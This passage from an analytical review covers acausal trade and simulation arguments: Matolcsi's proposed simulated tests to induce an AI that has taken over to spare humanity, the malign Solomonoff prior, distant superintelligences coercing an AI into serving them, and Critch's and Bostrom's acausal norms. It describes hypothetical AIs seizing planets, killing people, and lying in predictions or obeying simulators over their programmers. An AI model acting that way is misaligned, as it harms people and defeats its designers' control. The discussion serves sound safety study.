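How hard this is in practice depends on what the agent can observe. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each authorise Cecile to donate up to $100,000 to a charity on their behalf. Each gives her a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can distinguish a simulation from the real run. If the programs had to send the money from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would need a convincing replica of the banks.

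A known limit on the number of simulations can undo the cooperation. If everyone knows that the device stops after three, an agent that has watched three knows it is real and defects. An agent that has watched two can foresee this, so it has nothing to gain by cooperating, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the innermost simulation. Cooperation can survive a finite budget if the agents remain unsure where it ends. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a person who has to pull a lever for each new simulation and will run out of patience at some unpredictable point.

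Distant agents don't share a device or have each other's code, so the result is better evidence about how self-locating doubt works than about what A and B could do.

### Simulations run as tests

A simulator can also create the doubt without help from the agent it wants to influence. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that humanity do this for the sake of people it will never meet. Some civilisations like ours will keep control of the powerful AIs they build, and others will lose it. A civilisation that keeps control could later simulate many societies on the verge of building such an AI and see what each AI does after taking over.

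An AI passes the test if it leaves the humans free on Earth and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it can tell whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets, at best, a server to run on. An AI that has really taken over a planet can't rule out that it is taking this test, so it has a reason to spare the humans there.

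Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible. If it spares humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is in a test, so it should spare them if it puts the probability of a test above 1/11. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 civilisations out of 100 keep control and each runs one test, so there are 20 simulated takeovers and 80 real ones. The AI's chance of being in a test is 20 per cent, and sparing humanity gains it 10 × 0.2 − 0.8 = 1.2 planets on average. If every AI reasons this way, the 20 successful civilisations give up 200 planets so that the other 80 can keep one each.

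They could run more tests with smaller prizes, but the prizes would still have to total more than 80 planets, because AIs that value every planet equally won't give up 80 for less. Matolcsi accepts that the scheme works only because luckier worlds give up planets to help unluckier ones. He also accepts that it is a bad deal for someone who values every planet equally, but he favours it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

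Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the proposal, argued that a sensible AI should ignore the number of simulations and care only about how likely humans were to win and how much they would give it. Matolcsi agrees that this is true of an ideal maximiser, which would value one test with a prize of ten million planets as much as a million tests with prizes of ten planets each. But he thinks the first AI to take over might reason more like people do and respond more to a high probability of being in a test.

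### Objections to the tests

One group of objections concerns the resources such a deal would require. The AI researcher Nate Soares suspects that humanity's fate may already be almost settled. If success required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, only about one branch of history in 4 × 10²² would succeed. Even if the survivors in that branch gave up everything they had, they could hardly secure a single star for the others. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad, and adds that the resources could come from any civilisations roughly like ours, including those whose histories diverged from ours 200 years ago.

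The AI may also lose more than one planet by sparing humanity. If it would otherwise turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, leaving people alone delays its expansion, and distant galaxies move out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose it no more than one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. He thinks enough people would want to save their families that they would set aside one part in ten million, which would compensate the AI for that loss.

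Bushnaq pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. It could fill them with young AIs that pursue their own goals unpunished, so that any young AI would conclude it could probably do so safely. If humans rarely win, AIs would have far more resources for this than humans would. These decoys would lower a young AI's probability of being in a human test, but they wouldn't change the ratio of human tests to real takeovers, and an AI that counts planets only needs to compare the situations where its choice matters. The decoys would work better against an AI that acts on whichever explanation it finds most probable, the kind that Matolcsi's many small prizes are meant to sway.

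The AI and its simulators may also find it too hard to identify each other. The AI would have to guess who is simulating it, and there may be so many candidates with different wishes that it ignores them all. Matolcsi considers this possible but unlikely, since a society that came close to losing control of its AI has an obvious interest in simulating others in that position. Soares notes that the simulators don't know which AI to reward, since one may want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that they can recreate the process that produces such AIs and give each simulated AI whatever it turns out to want. This works only if the simulations produce each kind of AI about as often as real history does, because a kind they rarely produce would have little reason to spare anyone.

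Even an AI that understands the offer may not care about it. It may refuse to give up a planet it can see for ten that hypothetical simulators promise. Its goals may concern only the particular humans around it, or they may be so cruel that no decent civilisation would agree to fulfil them. It may also kill many people while taking over, even if this reduces its prize, because winning quickly matters more to it.

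The AI also has to believe that the tests will happen. Wei Dai argued that nothing people do now can bind their descendants, who may treat the promise as an adult treats a childhood vow to spend a fortune on comics. Another commenter replied that the AI won't know whether the promise holds either, and that a 50% chance would be enough. In the invented example, if only half of the successful civilisations keep the promise, the AI's chance of being in a test falls to one in nine. Sparing humanity still gains it an average of only about 0.2 planets.

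The tests also risk mindcrime. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated people to be unconscious, or to have actors from outside play them. He can't require the AI to be unconscious too, because if simulators never created conscious AIs, a conscious AI would know that it was real and could ignore the test. He therefore wants simulators to ensure that every AI they create ends up glad to have existed, including those that fail the test.

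### Free riders

Tom Davidson suggests in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* that if civilisations run simulations to find out whom to trade with, human history may be one of these simulations. He points out that our world is at the stage just before a civilisation can make binding deals, which is what a prospective trader would want to see. Even a simulation run for entertainment or social science would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they would trade, and its owner could sell that information to neighbours who trade with distant civilisations.

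The sale is a weak step in the argument. People often produce information that would be useful to somebody without selling it. An entertainer might also rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, which would make the simulation a poor guide to what real civilisations do. More basically, the simulators may not accept acausal trade, or may want nothing we could give them. Davidson says he isn't very sure of the conclusion.

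One reply is that trade through simulation in general has a *free-rider problem*. There are too many civilisations to simulate each one, so traders can only simulate a sample and base their generosity on the averages. A civilisation that gives nothing barely changes the averages and still receives what the others give, like a listener who enjoys public radio without donating. If enough civilisations give nothing for this reason, the trade collapses.

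Davidson answers that if every civilisation simulates a sample of a million others, each is simulated a million times on average, however many civilisations there are. Each civilisation could reward only those it sees being generous to the civilisations they simulate in turn. Suppose each reward takes *c* units from the giver and gives the recipient *b* units. A generous civilisation then gives up a million times *c* and can expect to receive a million times *b*, so it gains if *b* is greater than *c*.

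However, to see how A treats the civilisations A simulates, a simulator must also run A's simulations, and the civilisations in them are running simulations of their own. With a million at each level, the number of runs grows far faster than in the three-player games in which the ε program failed. Each civilisation could follow one randomly chosen branch, but it would learn much less. The sample also has to include civilisations like A. If A is so unusual that nobody's model of the universe produces it, A can take what others give and never be caught. Davidson leaves open whether civilisations could reach the generous equilibrium.

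### Becoming the most probable explanation

A simulator can also influence an agent without offering it anything. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an AI built to do what its programmers want. The AI identifies its programmers as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence simulates many AIs that this one can't distinguish from itself. The AI then concludes that the superintelligence is the most probable cause of its keystrokes, and begins to serve it.

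Arbital lists three conditions for this to happen. First, the AI must reason about what causes its observations. Second, it must expect distant superintelligences to care about its part of the universe and to treat their own choices as linked to the AI's beliefs about them. Third, the AI's goals must depend on its beliefs about its environment, so that changing those beliefs changes what it does.

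Nothing from the superintelligence ever reaches the AI, so the harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. The superintelligence would prefer not to run the simulations if the AI would expect them anyway. But an AI that models the superintelligence well would recognize a bluff, so the superintelligence may have to run them. This would use few resources compared with what it could gain by controlling everything the AI could later reach.

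Even an AI whose only goal is honest prediction might be vulnerable. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also from 2024, Matolcsi imagines people asking such an AI whether they would later be glad to have gone to war with aliens or to have accepted their demands. All the ordinary evidence favours war, but the AI then considers whether it is probably in a simulation. If it concludes that it is, and expects the simulators to make the war go badly, its honest forecast is that people would regret the war.

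An older version of the argument concerns *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that some short programs would describe simple universes where intelligent beings evolve and simulate ours. Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) that those beings could control a significant share of the predictions. If the program containing them were ten bits shorter than the true explanation, it would get 1,024 times the weight. The beings could predict accurately for years and lie only when an important decision depended on the answer.

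The blogger nostalgebraist raises several doubts in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No program can carry out Solomonoff induction, so the beings could never simulate anyone who used it. If they simulated a universe that was itself simulating theirs, their simulation would lag behind, and the decision they wanted to influence would already be in their past. A predictor meant for practical use would also favour fast programs, whereas the beings' program has to simulate a whole universe before it can predict anything.

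One reader replied that you can often manipulate a process without being able to reproduce it. An expert can guess how a government will choose among ten advisers and tailor her advice accordingly, without a replica of the government. nostalgebraist answered that some idealisations fail even when the error looks tiny, and suspected that this is one of them because the beings are part of what they are trying to predict.

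Cole Wyeth previously dismissed the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he gives it some credence because Solomonoff induction does not account for the predictor being part of the universe. He still has many reservations, and nobody seems to have turned the argument into a proof.

Christiano questions how much damage such beliefs would do to an actual AI. If the AI makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is in a simulation, its designers can correct them, as long as a few mistakes can't be fatal. An AI that was 99.999 per cent sure it was in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes. But he would call that a failure to learn, because after wrongly predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation, the AI should learn that such predictions tend to be wrong.

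The reply was that the AI might be right. If a distant superintelligence really runs a million simulations for every real AI, an AI that thinks it is probably simulated is correct, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs won't help. Experience may not help much either, because a simulated AI could see exactly what a real one would see until the simulator intervenes at one decisive moment.

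### An agent that never simulates anyone

An agent that refuses to simulate others can still be influenced by simulations of itself, because it can conclude by reasoning alone that they probably exist. This conclusion affects the agent's behaviour only if the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated, and the simulator controls either something the agent cares about or something that determines what its goals refer to. Reasoning abstractly, as Critch prefers, limits the harm an agent does to those it might have simulated, but doesn't protect the agent from others who simulate it.

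Distance gives A some protection because B has never seen A's program or surroundings. B therefore can't target A specifically and must simulate many agents that A might turn out to be. This is harder when A is complex and observes a great deal, and easier when A is a newly built AI and B is a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, so weaker agents are generally more exposed. Designers can reduce the exposure further by not defining an AI's goals in terms of whatever most probably causes its inputs. Arbital also suggests a check that uses a direct signal to the AI, which its designers can send regardless of what the AI believes about distant minds.

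Matolcsi thinks that humans are probably in a simulation too, for much the same reasons that apply to the AI in his proposal. He has tentatively concluded that this shouldn't change how people act. The AI would have a good guess about what its simulators wanted, but his only guess about ours is that they would want people to behave morally.

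## Norms that distant agents might share

Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* (2023) that distant agents who reason about one another will settle on shared rules, even if nobody simulates anybody, and that many of these rules will look like ordinary human decency. An *acausal norm* is a rule that distant agents would each arrive at and follow by reflecting on what the others would accept. Critch's argument has five premises:

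1. An agent gains more by producing what many distant agents value than by serving one of them.
2. Agents also influence what the others tolerate, partly by refusing some trades.
3. Agents who can't talk to each other converge on simple rules that many reasoners would think of.
4. Reflection on such a rule can validate it without an endless regress, as in Payor's lemma.
5. Rules about respecting boundaries are simple and useful to almost any agent, so they are likely to be among the results.

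### From one partner to many

A civilisation that makes paperclips for B can hope for a return only from B and others who like paperclips. Critch advises it to work out what distant civilisations generally value and produce that instead, so that many of them reward it.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a simple example of the gain. People can buy simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or "consensium", which everybody values. Each person gets a utility of 1 if they all buy simulations of themselves, and 1,000 if they all buy consensium. The example assumes that people have both private and shared goals. If their values had fully converged, they would buy consensium without a deal.

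The gain alone doesn't give any one agent a reason to contribute. Suppose each of 1,000 civilisations can make something worth 1 to itself and nothing to the others, or something worth 0.5 to all of them. If all choose the second, each gets 500. But a civilisation that switches alone gets only 0.5 from its own work instead of 1, so it should switch only if this makes the others more likely to switch too. With 999 others, it only has to raise each one's probability of switching by just over 0.1 percentage points. The first premise therefore requires some dependence between the agents' choices, but much less than a bargain with one partner does.

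The second premise is about deals that harm third parties. Suppose civilisation A likes happy animals, civilisation B likes gladiatorial combat, and each provides what the other wants. Civilisation C deals with neither but cares about the gladiators. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch points out that a rule against such deals is as easy to write down as the deals themselves. C can support the rule by refusing to trade with anyone who breaks it. Critch compares C's influence to a vote and calls the refusal an embargo.

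The two-way objection applies here too, since B will never see C's embargo. An embargo, like other conditional offers, can also be hard to tell apart from a threat.

### Focal points

Suppose two friends have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where or when, and both know they can't contact each other. Most people in this position choose the Eiffel Tower at noon because they expect the other person to, even if they don't like the tower. Such a choice is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

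Critch thinks norms can arise in the same way. A common practice is an obvious candidate for agents who want to agree on something, and their agreement makes it more common. He develops the idea in a 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, where he imagines asking members of every kind of successful civilisation whether some act is good or bad. They can't confer, and they all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. An act is *Schelling-good* if that answer would be "good". The definition describes how real agents would answer in an imaginary game and leaves open whether the act really is good. "Bad" here means only that something counts against an act, other things being equal.

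Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets stable expectations about who controls what. He argues that "bad" would be the most common answer:

- Any being or group that makes plans needs some stable control over its resources, so it is easy to imagine a civilisation that condemns stealing.
- It is hard to imagine one that openly praises stealing, since each part of it would have to guard its resources against every other part.
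- Intelligent beings would notice that the case against stealing is short and general while the case for it is contrived.
- Since they are all trying to match each other, even a small advantage for one answer makes it the obvious choice.

The rule also applies between groups, and between groups of groups. Critch expects that rules that work at every scale will help civilisations grow, and that more of the population will therefore hold them.

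He adds that a larger group makes the answer easier to guess. If each respondent independently has a 60 per cent chance of saying "bad", a majority of 101 respondents will say it about 98 per cent of the time. But a larger group only reduces the effect of individual quirks, so it won't help if A is wrong about which answer most civilisations favour. A may know only its own species, so it has less evidence for its guess than the friends in Paris, who know a great deal about people.

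Critch accepts that people may project their own intuitions onto aliens. He guards against this mainly by asking what civilisations need to function, instead of guessing what aliens like. This helps, but humans still judge which arguments are simple.

Some commenters doubted that the stealing example would generalise. One suggested that civilisations would condemn theft from their own group but approve of theft from outsiders. Critch replied that groups belong to larger groups, and theft between the smaller groups also harms the larger one. Another commenter imagined countless agents serving one superintelligence. These agents might take resources from each other without asking, because asking would waste time, and never think of stealing as a moral question. Critch answered that if a larger system constantly takes over a part's work, it is odd to treat the part as a separate agent.

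The commenters' most relevant question was whether it is bad to steal from a civilisation with which one has no causal connection. The nearest equivalent to theft would be accepting the benefits of an acausal trade without doing one's share, which is defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch expects morality to eventually rely on a notion of causation based on computation, so that distant agents need no special treatment, but he doesn't develop that notion in his reply. His argument from growth is also weaker here, because a rule between agents that never meet can't protect either of them from the other.

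A focal answer also needn't describe what people do. Critch grew up around communities where nearly everyone would have named "premarital sex is bad" as the expected answer, though most people were having premarital sex. Critch needs to show that agents would follow an acausal norm as well as recognise it, and the argument from focal points establishes at most that they would recognise it.

### Boundaries

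In Critch's usage, a *boundary* is an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in something more abstract, such as a computer network. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a garden, a firewall and a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

Critch contrasts the rule of getting someone's consent before entering their home with the rule of finding out each season's fashions and copying them. Many people feel that the second rule is shallower, and Critch thinks this is because the first protects a boundary. He gives similar rules for minds and companies. Someone allowed to influence another person's beliefs should give them true and helpful ones, and one company shouldn't have unrestricted access to another's bank accounts.

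Aliens should get our consent "in some fashion" before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations should get our consent before filling our region with copies of themselves, their ideas or their artefacts.

Critch expects such rules because he thinks beings need boundaries to exist and function, so almost any being that reflects on the matter should find respecting boundaries agreeable. He calls this a start and leaves the full argument for later. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found the idea somewhat plausible but far from clear, and thought Critch had produced little convincing mathematics to support it.

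One reader thought preferences would be a simpler basis for norms than boundaries. People object to intruders in their homes far more strongly than to unfashionable clothes, so a rule that gave weight to strong preferences would explain why Critch treats the two cases differently. The two proposals differ when someone has a strong preference about what happens within another person's boundary. If I desperately want my neighbour to share my religion, the reader's rule gives my preference some weight, but Critch's doesn't entitle me to interfere.

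Distant agents can't visit or invade each other. Copies of B can appear in A's region only if someone there makes them, for example by simulating B and following the simulation's instructions. The person running the simulation may have agreed to this, but others in the region may not have. In this case, Critch's rule mainly restricts what A's members may do to one another.

### What Payor's lemma adds

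Critch describes moral reflection as self-referential. You reflect on the policy of supporting a norm if reflection shows that it checks out. If that policy checks out, you support the norm. He thinks moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have been doing roughly this for a long time. He cites Payor's lemma to show that such reasoning can reach a conclusion.

The lemma assumes a group that will do x once it can prove that it is trustworthy about x, meaning that it will do x if it proves that it will. The proof works for any x, good or bad. Such a group will provably do x whether x is "everyone stays out of regions where they haven't been invited" or "everyone seizes whatever regions they can".

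No group can have both dispositions in the form the lemma requires. If it did, the formal system would prove that the group both stays out and seizes regions, which is impossible if the system is consistent. The group's initial disposition, which the lemma assumes, therefore determines which norm it follows.

One commenter on the lemma compared it to an *assurance contract*, in which people promise to pay for a project if enough others promise too. They still have to decide whether the project is worth funding before they sign.

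Critch could reply that a norm checks out only if it also holds up under questions about fairness and harm. Reflection could then favour good norms over bad ones, but it would do so because of those questions, not the lemma. The argument from focal points is a better attempt to explain why agents would choose one norm over another.

Using the lemma also requires searching for proofs, which is difficult in practice. Partly for that reason, the reviewer doubted that the lemma is the right model of acausal trade, but still expected superrationality to have some other mathematical justification.

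Human reflection could miss a norm. The reviewer imagined that most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for some reason nobody on Earth has thought of. There would then be a norm against them, and even a great deal of human moral philosophy would probably not reveal it.

### Merging values instead

Wei Dai asked Critch why distant civilisations would end up with norms at all, when each could instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function and merge that function with everyone else's.

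The blogger Scott Alexander had called such a merger a *values handshake*. Suppose one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and they meet in space. Both can predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. Instead of fighting, they could rewrite themselves as a single AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This avoids the destruction of a war and lets the new AI use each resource for the product it suits better.

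Alexander then extends the idea to superintelligences that never meet. Each estimates what kinds of superintelligence exist elsewhere and replaces its own values with an average of everyone's. They may give weak members extra weight, since each of them could have turned out weak. Together they form an alliance that maximises the total utility of all its members, which he notes is what utilitarians mean by the moral law. He presented this as an April Fools' Day speculation and said he still had to think parts of it through.

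If Alexander is right, the merged agents have no separate values that boundaries could protect. They would respect a boundary only when doing so increased the total.

Critch replied that agents need boundaries to merge safely. Suppose A and B must divide 12 planets and each values every planet equally. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, B can rewrite its values to count each planet three times as much, and the merged agent will then give B all 12. If they maximise the product, tripling B's utility doesn't change the best division, which is still six planets each. Critch cites the researcher Scott Garrabrant for the view that multiplying utilities, unlike adding them, is like having a boundary between the agents.

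The agents must also check that no coalition could overthrow the merged values. For these reasons, Critch regards boundaries as more fundamental than utilities. The example supports this view to the extent that agents need protection before they merge, but it doesn't show that they would keep any boundaries afterwards.

A handshake is harder between distant AIs because each can only infer that the other has rewritten itself, whereas two AIs that meet could watch each other do it. Alexander thinks joining would always be better for a superintelligence, even for purely selfish reasons. That is true only if the agents' values are weighted appropriately, since an agent with many resources may lose from an equal weighting, and only if the other agents' decisions depend on its own.

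Wei Dai also worried that if most civilisations lose control of the AIs they build, misaligned AIs may make up most of the population whose norms Critch wants to predict. Critch's reply dealt only with merging. Misaligned AIs have plans and resources to protect, so they too might favour respect for boundaries. But a rule that protected each AI's territory from outsiders could protect an AI that had taken over a planet and do nothing for the people who used to control that planet.

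### Agents with little to fear

A civilisation that nobody can harm has less reason to respect others' boundaries. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* argues that the more powerful an agent is, the less it gains from cooperating. But even a very powerful agent may not know whether a stronger one exists, and this doubt gives it some reason to cooperate. The commenter sees no reason to think the doubt would exactly cancel the advantage of power, and concludes that the values of powerful agents should count for more, though not quite in proportion to their power.

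Suppose a civilisation can take 10 units from weaker neighbours, and a stronger one, if it exists, could take 40 from it. If all civilisations make the same choice, restraint is better whenever the chance that a stronger one exists is above a quarter. But if its restraint makes the stronger civilisation only 20 percentage points less likely to attack, restraint saves at most 8 units, even if the stronger civilisation certainly exists, so raiding is better. Uncertainty about whether a stronger civilisation exists therefore protects the weak only if the strong also think their choices are closely connected to those of anyone stronger.

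It is also unclear whose boundaries count. The reviewer suggests that humans might not be advanced enough to qualify. Other civilisations may also already regard us as defectors because of how we treat animals, and think it acceptable to defect against us in return. A reader asked why aliens would bother to get our consent when we can contribute so little to them.

One answer is that a rule without exceptions is simpler. If civilisations may ignore anyone below a certain level, they have to agree on the level, and each must worry that others will set it too high. Critch also expects the norms to tolerate civilisations that take time to work them out, since almost everyone would want that time. Humans who rely on this tolerance have a reason to extend something similar to animals, which can never work them out.

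### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, starts from the imbalance of power. The *cosmic host* is whatever entity or group's preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, people running simulations, or gods. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. For example, the universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilisations, or we may be in a simulation.

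The host's members might develop shared norms because advanced societies tend to reach similar values, because they interact, or because they model each other's choices. Even members in conflict might prefer a common authority strong enough to stop them fighting.

Bostrom argues that we would have both prudential and moral reasons to follow such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may affect things we care about. One moral reason is like a guest's reason for following the rules of the house, even if they seem odd. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, we also have a reason to trust the host's judgement. Its members know far more than we do about almost everything else, so we have little reason to think that we understand morality better.

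He recommends building superintelligence that would be a "good cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest about its own claims. It might keep some resources for its own purposes and have some say in the norms, but it shouldn't decide how much say it gets. The host might count votes by civilisation, by person or by available energy, and the choice could greatly affect the result. Suppose nine civilisations control one galaxy each and favour a rule of consent, while a tenth controls 91 galaxies and opposes it. The rule has 90 per cent support by civilisation but 9 per cent by galaxy.

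Critch gives individual civilisations more freedom than Bostrom does. He urges readers to take time to consider whether they like the idea of broadly agreeable norms influencing them, so that they have a chance to reject those norms. His later essay argues that it would be Schelling-bad for one civilisation to threaten another with force to make it give up its local values. On Bostrom's account, such protection depends on what the host favours.

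*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 critique, distinguishes norms from domination. A norm lasts because several agents expect each other to comply. If a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it while giving up almost nothing, that is domination. The moral reasons for deference are then weaker, and the reasons that remain are mostly prudential.

The critique also describes three ways cosmic norms could form. Civilisations might meet, influence regions they don't control, or model each other without contact. The critique calls the last the most speculative, because very different civilisations may reason in ways that are hard to model, and their choices may be only weakly correlated. Some civilisations may not want to influence anyone. They might hide for fear of attack, or stay dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient.

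The critique proposes a minimal set of norms that reflective, cooperative agents might adopt:

- Keep an accurate picture of the world and avoid self-deception.
- Give some moral weight to every being whose welfare matters.
- Put the prevention of extreme suffering first.
- Compromise with other agents in proportion to how closely one's choices are linked to theirs.
- Prefer reversible actions.

Respect for boundaries isn't on the list, though some of these norms would discourage invasions. Critch and his critic are both human and write for much the same readers, yet they start with different norms. This is weak evidence that very different beings wouldn't settle on the same norms without talking to each other.

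### Simulating others without consent

Critch's rule about distant civilisations concerns what they bring into our region. If B simulates the people of Earth on its own computers, nothing enters our region, so B doesn't break this rule as stated. But if the simulated people are conscious, they have bodies, homes and minds, and B controls all of these without asking. A general rule of consent seems to forbid this.

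B can't ask the simulated people for consent before it creates them. It might instead work out by abstract reasoning whether they would agree, which might satisfy Critch's phrase "in some fashion". B could also ask them early in the simulation, but it would already have created them without their consent, and stopping the simulation might kill anyone who refused. Asking for consent would also ruin some simulations. For example, the AI in Matolcsi's proposed test has to be unsure whether it is being tested.

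Critch doesn't regard simulation as wrong in itself. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* classes both exploring shared norms together "through simulation, reasoning, and discourse" and preferring consent to seizure as Schelling-good. A detailed simulation of people who haven't agreed to it would help explore shared norms but go against the preference for consent.

Alexander's alliance relies much more on simulation. Its members simulate universes they can't reach, and might copy people who die there into simulated lives as a reward for good behaviour. Since the alliance maximises total utility, it would not object to simulating people without consent if their lives were good enough.

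Bostrom counts simulators among the host's possible members. He suggests that they might have reasons not to interfere with the people they simulate, though he doesn't propose a norm against creating such people. He compares these simulators to parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would make the child choose to. The parents might refuse out of respect for the child's autonomy, while still hoping the child chooses the farm. Such restraint would protect simulated people from some kinds of control, but it wouldn't give them a say in whether they came to exist.

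If nearly all civilisations refused to simulate conscious beings without consent, conscious agents would have little reason for self-locating doubt, which would weaken one of Bostrom's main arguments for a host. Good evidence that we are in a simulation would also be evidence that at least one powerful civilisation doesn't follow such a norm, since nobody remembers agreeing to be simulated.

### Norms and AI safety

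Critch doesn't think that acausal norms would make AI safe. In *Acausal normalcy*, he points out that norms aren't laws of physics and that humans often treat each other badly. He strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms either. In a reply to a reader, he agreed that humanity seems quite likely to destroy itself with AI fairly soon. He also rejects the worry that acausal norms might forbid a species to protect its own survival. Most species want to go on existing, so he doesn't expect them to support such a rule.

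Bostrom is more hopeful that a superintelligence could work out what the norms are. He expects it to comply if the reasons for following them are prudential. If the reasons are purely moral, its compliance may depend on whether it cares about morality, which intelligence alone doesn't guarantee.

Critch and Bostrom also draw different conclusions about building AI. Critch thinks that, on most views people actually hold, acausal considerations only strengthen the case for familiar values such as honesty and nonviolence. Bostrom thinks the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, since this would extend the host's influence to our region. The host might therefore dislike delays that greatly raise the chance that nobody ever builds it. He adds that the host might accept shorter delays, and might prefer that people solve alignment first if the resulting AI would respect the host's norms.

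Someone who accepts Critch's account of focal points may still not know how to act on it. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* suggested that if you asked the whole cosmos whether to follow your own moral judgement or the cosmic answer, the cosmic answer would be to follow your own judgement. The commenter wanted to act on an overall moral view, which would sometimes mean following a focal point and sometimes not. Critch replied that this sounded correct and healthy.
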